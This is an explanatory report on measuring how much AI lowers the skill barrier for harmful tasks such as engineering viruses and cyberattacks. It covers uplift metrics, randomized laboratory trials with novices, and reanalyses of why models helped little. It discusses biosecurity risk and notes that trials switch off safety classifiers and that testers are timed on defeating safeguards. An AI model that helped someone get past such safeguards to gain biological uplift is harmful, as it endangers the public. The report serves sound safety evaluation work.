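# Measuring how much AI lowers the skill barrier for harmful tasks

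## What marginal uplift means and how it can be measured

Marginal uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what a person can do, compared with using only the other resources available. Dangerous tasks such as growing a virus or breaking into a computer network have a *skill barrier*, the knowledge and practice a person needs to have a realistic chance of success. Researchers measure marginal uplift to test the disputed claim that AI lowers this barrier for *novices*, people with little or no training in the field.

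Specialists disagree about how much AI lowers the skill barrier for harmful tasks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the scientific evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological attacks. A year later, several AI companies were warning that their models might soon give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) noted. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as help. A model can give correct instructions that the reader is unable to carry out, and even a model with patchy knowledge can help someone who is stuck. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for safety research to measure how much more harm people can do with a model than with conventional tools. Most current tests check only whether the model ever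 produces dangerous text.

The word itself is unsettled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists definitions that contradict one another: the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used "uplift" for the improvement of one model version over another. For a skill barrier the useful quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

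marginal uplift = P(success with AI and other tools) − P(success with other tools alone)

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so a trial estimates the two probabilities by randomly assigning people to two groups, one with AI and one without. The group without AI, which usually has ordinary internet access, is the *control group*.

### One result, several descriptions

The increase from one probability to another can look large or small depending on how it is calculated. Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, modelled the threat of a lone attacker who engineers a virus, and estimated what share of each of three groups could make one in a laboratory, now and with a future AI that coaches them. The shares are assumptions about a hypothetical AI model, and the last three columns of the table are calculated from them.

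| Group | Baseline | With AI coach | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | 2.7 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 1% | 11% | 10 points | 11 | 12.2 |
| Others | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 10.1 |

The PhDs gain more when uplift is measured as a difference, but the graduates gain more when it is measured as a ratio. The choice of measure therefore affects whether AI appears to produce *skill levelling* (it helps weaker performers more, so the gap narrows) or *skill multiplying* (it helps those who already have skill more). Here the gap between PhDs and graduates widens from 19 points to 29, while the PhDs' advantage as a multiple shrinks from twentyfold to less than fourfold, so anyone who claims that AI levels skills has to say on which scale. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the related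 point that states and well-funded groups may gain less in relative terms because they start high, yet a modest increase in their capability can matter more.

The number of people who become capable also depends on the size of the group. Righetti put the PhDs at about 150,000 people and the graduates at about 20 million, so a 20-point gain makes about 30,000 more PhDs capable, while a 10-point gain does the same for about two million graduates.

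The odds ratio can make uplift look larger than it is when success is common. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rise in the success rate from 50% to 80% gives an odds ratio of 4, though people succeed only 1.6 times as often. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the plain ratio of success rates. Statisticians like odds ratios because the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes produces them.

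Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the plain ratio because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they propose to treat that as a flag for a new capability. A small trial can trigger this flag too easily, since one success among 50 AI users and none among 50 controls is enough, although the difference is only two percentage points. A ratio of scores is also not the same as a ratio of probabilities. Many published uplift figures compare marks for written plans, and a plan with twice the marks can still be certain to fail if it keeps one fatal error. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute figures with a simpler example: 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

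Success rates also depend on how much time a trial allows. Suppose a task takes 40 hours unaided and 10 hours with AI. A 50-hour trial would find no uplift because everyone finishes, while a 20-hour trial would find an uplift of 100 percentage points because only the participants with AI finish. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) accounts for this by modeling the chance of success as a function of time invested, with one curve for a world with the AI assistant and one for a world without it. Uplift is the gap between the curves, and a trial with one deadline measures it at only one point.

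### Attempts, success rate and harm

People often run three effects together when they say that AI "enables" crime. More people may become able to make an attempt at all. Each attempt may succeed more often. And one person may make more attempts, like a fraudster who used to write ten messages a day and now sends ten thousand. They belong in one formula:

expected harm = attempts × success rate per attempt × harm per success

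where attempts are the number of people who try, times the attempts each one makes. Take 100 people who try twice a year with a 5% success rate, which gives ten successes. If AI raises the rate to 7%, there are 14. If AI leaves the rate alone and lets each person try six times, there are 30, and a trial that measures success per attempt reports no uplift whatever.

The average success rate can fall while the number of successful attacks rises, so a defender who sees clumsier attacks on average can't conclude that fewer are succeeding. Suppose 100 skilled attackers succeed 20% of the time, and AI draws in 1,000 newcomers who succeed 2% of the time. Successes double from 20 to 40, while the average success rate falls from 20% to under 4%.

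*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula of this kind to nine types of cyberattack. It separates efficacy uplift (a higher success rate), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger and better defended victims). In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. The division into types of uplift will stay useful longer than these results, which deserve little weight. Human experts estimated only one scenario, and language models playing experts estimated the rest. On the scenario that both covered, the humans' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers.

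Righetti's model also depends on the attempt rate. He kept the PhDs' rate at about 0.3 attempts per million people a year and doubled the graduates' from 0.03 to 0.06, reasoning that people try what looks feasible. The estimated chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% on the higher figure. No trial can check the doubling, because volunteers do what the researchers ask.

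### Five steps and a bottleneck

Most serious harmful tasks are chains, and help with one link may do little for the whole. Take an invented task with five steps: planning, buying supplies, hands-on work, testing and delivery. A novice succeeds at them with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them, or *end-to-end success*, is the product:

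0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.086

An AI that makes planning and buying flawless raises this to 0.12. One that doesn't help with either but doubles success at the hands-on work, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises it to 0.17. The hands-on work is the *bottleneck*, the step that most limits how often the whole task succeeds. Doubling success at any step would double the overall probability, but planning already succeeds with probability 0.9, so perfecting it would multiply the overall probability by only 1.11. Perfecting the hands-on work would multiply it by 3.3. Bottlenecks often consist of *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down, so it is uncertain how much a machine that produces text can help with them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a laboratory trial with 153 beginners in which AI seemed to help with individual steps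 but had no significant effect on completing the whole task.

Multiplying the step rates assumes that success at one step does not change the odds at another, but a person who is careful at one step tends to be careful at the others. If the 30% who manage the hands-on work also succeed at every other step, the end-to-end rate is 0.3, more than three times the product of 0.086. Perfecting the planning then adds nothing, because everyone it helps still fails at the hands-on work. If the people who manage the hands-on work tend to fail at delivery, the rate can drop below 0.086, even to zero. Multiplying step rates from separate experiments can therefore give the wrong end-to-end rate. A trial that follows the same people through every step avoids this problem, though it may leave very few successes to count.

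Repeated attempts also raise the end-to-end success rate. If one attempt at the hands-on work has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 0.66, and the end-to-end rate becomes 0.19. An AI that only saves time can therefore raise the success rate by allowing more attempts, provided that a failed attempt neither ruins the attacker nor alerts anyone.

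### What each kind of evidence can identify

If a controlled trial assigns access to AI at random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would explain is caused by the AI. But the result is established only for those participants, that task, that model and that deadline. Real attackers do not volunteer, so students and professionals with different motives stand in for them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. One of them said that somebody who has never used AI may show little uplift today and a good deal after six months of practice. A low result can therefore reflect participants' inexperience with AI more than the limits of what it can do.

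Expert effort estimates are based on how long skilled people take to do a task, or how long they judge it would take them. Researchers use these times to find the *time horizon* of an AI agent (a model that runs tools and takes many steps by itself), which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Forecasts by experts are a similar method. Both are easier to update than trials when a new model appears. But they measure how hard a task is for an expert, which doesn't establish how much a beginner gains from AI, because a job that takes a professional two hours may take a beginner two months or be impossible for them.

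Observing criminal markets shows whether anyone is actually attempting harmful tasks, which the other methods do not measure. Forum posts, price lists and complaint figures record the behaviour of real offenders. But there is no control group, so when fraud rises after a new tool appears, researchers cannot know how much fraud there would have been without it. Forum posts also leave out competent criminals who keep quiet.

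Researchers disagree about how to interpret a trial that finds no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and positive evidence that an effect is small before anyone calls a model safe. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a stricter significance level than usual, 0.005, for new causal claims. At a given sample size, this means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes dropping formal tests and describing how AI changes what people do in the lab. For a decision about releasing a model, the argument that a miss is worse than a false alarm seems the strongest. But the smallest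 effect that Vaccaro and colleagues offer as an example, a fivefold rise, is a lax threshold. By the harm formula, doubling the success rate doubles the damage, and a trial sized for fivefold effects can easily miss a doubling.

### Compared with what?

The practice of subtracting what people could already do comes largely from a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. In 2023 critics pointed out that these models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others noted that it was already on the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that comparison into a method. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, and then gives evidence of the *marginal risk*, the added danger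 relative to closed models or older technology. Finally, the analyst assesses how hard the added danger is to defend against and states the assumptions. An earlier policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), had proposed the same comparison.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because a model that someone has adapted to a particular victim is far easier for a non-expert to use than Photoshop. The cybersecurity judgment reflected conditions at the time, and by the end of 2025 Murray and colleagues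 were citing cases in which AI had given attackers meaningful help.

The method has since spread into company policy, where the baseline is shifting. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some developers now measure their models against rivals' models, and allow themselves weaker protections if a rival has released a similar model with less protection. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. If novices succeed at a task 5% of the time without modern AI, and five releases each add three percentage points, their success rate rises to 20%, but each release looks minor against a post-AI baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. The post-AI comparison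 shows what one more release adds, but measuring how much AI has lowered a skill barrier requires the pre-AI comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still lack systematic baselines.

Control groups that don't use AI are getting hard to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now build AI into their results and that control participants can use a chatbot at home. If 30% of them do so and benefit as much as the AI group, a true uplift of ten points would be measured as seven. The model being tested can also change. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw the same model begin to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its study.

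### Arms, proxy tasks and safeguards

Comparing people with and without AI shows whether AI helps, but not whether the person still contributes. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three arms: people alone with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. If AI alone does as well as people with AI, the person is only passing on its output, and the skill barrier for that task has nearly gone. If people with AI beat both other arms, human judgement still contributes, and skill probably still helps. The AI-alone arm suits computer tasks such as hacking, where researchers ran a trial with 157 people and later reran it with AI agents. In a laboratory, this arm would need a robot to do the physical work.

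*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The study divided participants in another way. One group planned without the model on day one and revised with it on day two, another planned without it and stopped, and a third had it from the start. This separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. However, no group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so the measured improvement includes any gain from a night's sleep and a second look. The non-experts were also not complete beginners, since those in biology needed at least one relevant college course and could be partway through a degree.

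No ethics board would approve the real task, so trials use a *proxy task*, a harmless one that needs much the same skills. The results are useful only if the proxy resembles the real task closely enough. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on 18 features, such as expertise and materials, and checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their illustration, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But the coefficients are placeholders, and they would give even a proxy with no similarity a 68% chance, so the method still badly needs data. Even with that data, nobody could test the prediction on the harmful task itself. A proxy also covers only one route to the harm, and as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, a null result there does not rule out uplift on untested routes.

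The designer of a trial must also choose whether to leave on the model's *safeguards*, the refusals, filters and account controls that developers use to stop misuse. A trial with safeguards on estimates how much the public product helps an ordinary user, while a trial with them off estimates how much the underlying model could help someone who gets past them. The second estimate is more relevant for open models, since users can train the refusals away. For closed models, the relevant figure lies between the two and depends on how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* accounts for this effort by having testers try to defeat the safeguards, then using the time they need to help estimate how much help a real attacker would get.

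### Prices as a measure of the barrier

People without a criminal skill could hire someone who had it long before chatbots existed. *Crime-as-a-service* is the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour to customers who could not produce them themselves. For a buyer who cares only about the result, the barrier is whichever takes less money and effort, learning the skill or paying for the service. AI changes little for that buyer if doing the task with AI still takes more money and effort than buying the service. It may matter more to sellers, by cutting their costs or letting them offer new products, such as the real-time face swapping that the business Haotian AI sells to scammers.

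In a competitive market, a good's price tends towards what the seller spends on equipment, labour and risk, so it can be a rough measure of how hard something is to do. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of prices for the text-message verification that a fake online account needs. In the year to July 2025, verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. Because this barrier comes from hardware and regulation, an AI that writes better does not lower it.

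Prices respond to demand as well. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, with no sign that accounts had become harder to make. A list price can also understate the cost of a working account, because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At $0.26 a try without refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first provider and under $0.30 from the second.

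## A laboratory trial with 153 beginners in biology

The skill of producing a virus has no list price, as fake accounts do, so the best evidence about that barrier comes from experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far, a randomized trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work. By the time the trial ran, from June to August 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR noted. But a written test doesn't show whether a beginner can use the answers at a laboratory bench. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, compares this to memorizing a driver's manual, which doesn't guarantee that someone can drive, in its summary *Does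 frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong and colleagues recruited novices in the Boston area through universities, social media and community events. They defined a novice as an adult with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the trial's main techniques. The 153 participants differed from the general public. Most were undergraduates, about half studied a biological subject, and they averaged about 115 on a reasoning test near the end of the trial, compared with 100 for the general population.

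Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI, so that the groups would differ in access to AI but not in training. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus AI. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including two that came out during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

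The control group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the group's 76 members later reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Neither group could ask another person for help. Both groups could read online forums but not post, and the study's computers blocked email and messaging.

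Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and a further task, measuring RNA. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

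Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They registered the full statistical plan later, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so that the assessors could not tell which group a sample came from. On the second day, the team relaxed the requirement for moving on from the warm-up because few people were passing. After the trial, it cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original target, because it had supplied too little material for that target to be realistic. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. The team made all these changes before unblinding, so nobody could have chosen them to favour one group.

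Completing the core tasks was still easier than carrying out the whole process outside the study. Participants did not have to buy anything or set up a laboratory, and they never used the product of one task in the next, because the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task.

### Nine people finished

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The head counts below follow from the published percentages.

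| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

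The P value for the last row is 0.759, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well relative to the control group about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 AI users and 40 of 64 controls succeeded at this task (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is one of several comparisons, with no correction for their number, and excluding people with poor attendance can undo the balance that random assignment created. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

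Active Site attributes the low completion rate to the need to succeed at all three core tasks, but multiplying the tasks' success rates predicts far too few finishers. Only people who had succeeded with cells could attempt the virus task, so finishing depended on producing the virus and assembling the DNA. If success at these two tasks were unrelated, about two people in each group would have finished. In fact, five controls and four AI users did, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed at both. More AI users than controls produced the virus (14 against nine), but only four of those AI users had also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the controls.

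The trial found no sign of either skill levelling or skill multiplying. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to check. On that task, a reasoning score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly double the odds of success, and this link was about as strong with AI as without it. Earlier biology experience made no measurable difference in either group. A test on 153 people would detect only a strong interaction, so this is weak evidence that AI helps everyone equally.

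### What the trial could have detected

"No significant difference" would be informative if the trial had been likely to detect a difference that mattered. Based on pilot simulations, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of AI users would finish. They planned for about 75 people per group, which would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and forecasters surveyed separately had expected 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers, experts or forecasters had assumed.

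If AI doubled the completion rate from the control group's 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten AI users would finish on average. With five finishers among the controls, the AI group needed 13 for a significant result. Allowing for chance variation in both groups, the trial had about a 29% chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues put the chance at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which from this baseline means a slightly smaller rise, to 12.3%. Their figure is probably higher because it rests on an approximation that overstates the chance of detection when so few people succeed. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling would take around 380 people per group, five times as many as the trial had in each.

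The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate, but it would almost certainly have detected a fivefold rise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in individual skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the core completion rate by 1.32, with a 95% chance, if the model is right, that the true figure lies between 0.69 and 2.35. The raw ratio was 0.79, a loss rather than a gain. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses results from the tasks on which the AI group did better. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but the result for DNA assembly gives some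 reason to doubt that it does. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Active Site concludes, with some confidence, that there was no large effect. This holds if "large" means more than about two and a half times, but it gives little reassurance to a policymaker who would worry about a doubling.

### Progress through intermediate steps

Pass or fail is a crude measure when most people fail, so Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, from starting the task to final success, and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later counts.

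They then analysed each task with an ordinal model, a regression for outcomes that can be ranked but have no natural unit. It estimates the odds that someone with AI gets further than someone without it. The probability that AI helped, given the data (the posterior probability), was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is decent evidence that AI helped people get further.

A posterior probability of 96% means that the effect is very likely above zero, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. The model also assumes that AI multiplies the odds of completing each step of a task by the same factor, so help with the early steps raises the estimated effect even if it doesn't lead to more successes. In DNA assembly, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, where it fell behind. Its members first requested materials sooner than the controls did, but they requested the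 correct materials at a similar rate.

Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That could well be true of an attacker who has more than eight weeks, but it depends on whether people could complete the remaining steps with more time. The trial can't show this because it stopped at eight weeks.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Models that beat experts on written tests helped beginners only a little, and the reason is disputed. Hong and colleagues suggest that tacit knowledge partly explains it. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less confident that AI was helping, while the controls became more confident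 that it would have helped them.

The success rates don't fit this explanation very well. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. But it was the easiest of the core tasks, and more than half of the control group managed it without a mentor or AI. It was also the task with the clearest signs that AI helped.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue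 that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic skills, so lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year.

Most of those students have teachers and years to learn, so the numbers are weak evidence of what a person working alone could do. The trial is a better test, and its results are mixed. The results for growing cells fit the estimate of a few weeks, but fewer than a fifth of the participants had assembled the DNA after eight weeks. If basic manual skills are quick to learn, something else must have kept most participants from assembling it.

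Wrong advice from the models may well explain the lack of uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the trial's records by SecureBio and RAND. The team reconstructed what each participant had done and when, and read the conversations with the models. It concentrated on an early part of the DNA task that takes no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set of 17 and a method for joining them. A model with the relevant information should have been able to get this right.

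In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 AI users had asked for materials, and 56 of them had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, which put the success rate for the hands-on work at 21%. But many of the 56 had asked for incorrect pieces as well as the correct ones. The SecureBio and RAND team checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in the last attempt. Only 33 people had used the right ones, and four of those had used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work was as high as 41%.

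By this count, 31 of the 65 AI users who failed had made a mistake unrelated to hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for this task. These findings make it hard to attribute the weak result to a lack of tacit knowledge alone. But the hands-on work was also difficult, since 17 of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed.

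This one choice could have changed the trial's result. If all 60 AI users who asked for materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of controls. In the most extreme case, all 14 AI users who produced the virus would also have assembled the DNA. The AI group's completion rate would then have been 18%, nearly three times the control group's, and the effect would have been significant.

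These figures are upper limits. People who chose correctly may have been more capable or more careful, in which case fewer than 41% of the other 31 would have completed the task even if they had chosen correctly. The counts also cover only the AI group. Controls had to make the same choice without AI, and slightly more of them completed the task, so it isn't clear how many of the errors came from the models and how many the participants would have made anyway.

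Participants may also have used the models badly. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, pointed out in reflections published by METR that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells. People who are struggling probably ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from using AI more. Still, the finding suggests that simply telling novices to use AI more would not have changed much.

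### Whether newer models would help more

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made on the same questions. The newer models also handle badly worded requests better, which matters for novices, who often don't know what information to give a model. They suggest that future trials could find greater uplift.

Comparing answers can't show how much greater the effect would be. A beginner may misread a correct answer or fail to carry it out. A better first answer would also change the next question, so the old conversations can't be used to predict what would happen after the first few exchanges. Only a trial that randomly assigns new participants to work with or without a 2026 model could show whether better advice leads to more successes.

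There is also evidence that the newer models remain unreliable on larger problems. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on complete designs for DNA assembly experiments, whereas the SecureBio and RAND team had looked at a single decision. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the time on tasks that required developing a full procedure. With ten attempts at each of those 50 tasks, it produced at least one valid answer for 36, but that helps only someone who can tell which answer is valid, and a novice usually can't. Failures often came from misunderstanding the purpose of the experiment, which led the model to leave out a necessary control, for instance, and rarely from missing basic facts. The paper warns that such systems are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them.

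Findings about older models tend to go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited results on 20 models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were capability failures that newer models no longer show. Wrong advice about DNA pieces is this kind of failure, so the trial is an unreliable guide to AI in late 2026. The control group's results should last longer, because they measure what beginners can do without AI.

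There appear to be no reported results from laboratory trials with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated trials with more advanced models as future work. Righetti had proposed running a trial every six months, and he sees the shortage of people able to organise them as a bigger obstacle than the cost, which was $1.9 million for this trial. Setting up this trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so even a well-staffed programme would usually report on models that developers had already replaced.

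### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller trial, with 10 people, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Staff with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five controls had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three AI users and one control completed all the steps at the first attempt. After a second attempt, four AI users and three controls had done so. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three AI users and two controls.

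Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as three successes to one about a quarter of the time. With one success in the control group, the result would have been statistically significant only if all five AI users had succeeded. Experts also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. The researchers describe the study as a pilot and do not claim to have measured the size of any uplift.

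The researchers want to drop significance tests because, they argue, people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each stage, and let everyone attempt every stage even if they failed an earlier one. Such records can suggest where to intervene. In an early version of the study, a model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This confusion led the researchers to propose that models could refuse to give novices specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

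The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports part of this argument, because the notebooks and conversations revealed a cause of failure that wasn't visible in the completion rates. But a list of mistakes can't show whether AI raises the chance of success, because people without AI make mistakes too. The red-button problem also seemed to go away when the team switched to o1, so detailed descriptions of errors can go out of date even faster than success rates. A good trial needs enough people to compare the groups and enough detail to explain the result.

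The Los Alamos researchers also recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any uplift stands out. The Active Site trial came close to meeting that condition, but the AI group also did badly, which left too few successes to learn much from. Hard tasks can reveal a dramatic effect, but they make a moderate one difficult to measure.

### Novices or experts

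A common objection to these trials is that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with laboratory training starts much closer to success, so a little help may be enough to make them dangerous. Training also makes the help more useful. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, an expert can recognise a wrong answer that a novice may miss, and can ask a precise follow-up question. Many of the AI users who chose the wrong DNA pieces would probably have noticed if they had been trained biologists. The same models could therefore have helped a graduate student considerably more than they helped these beginners.

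One reply is that novices far outnumber experts, so even a small gain can make many more people capable, as in Righetti's model of a lone attacker. Another is that much of the public worry about AI and biology is about people without training, and only a trial with such people can test it. Studying novices is also more practical, because teams of experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and research with more dangerous potential needs closer supervision.

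Righetti himself accepts much of the objection. He says the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, and he wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. Active Site has named PhD students as a possible group for later trials. No laboratory trial of AI assistance for trained biologists appears to have been published, though they may be the group best able to use that help.

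## Trials of biological knowledge and planning

AI helps beginners a great deal with written biology problems, although it gave them little measurable benefit at the laboratory bench. The main evidence comes from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave people with little experience of biology eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. It compared those who could use AI with those who had only the internet. Participants did all the work on a computer.

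### Eight tests

Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered short questions from six of the tests over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with or without AI, and most did a single long task. All participants were classed as novices based on their own reports, although one person working without AI wrote of drawing on past laboratory work.

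The time limit was 90 minutes per question on four of the tests and between four and 13 hours on the rest. AI users could put the same question to several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group searched the web with AI summaries turned off.

The best known of the eight is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. With five statements, guessing would be right about 3% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the controls scored 0.051, not far above guessing, and the AI users scored 0.277.

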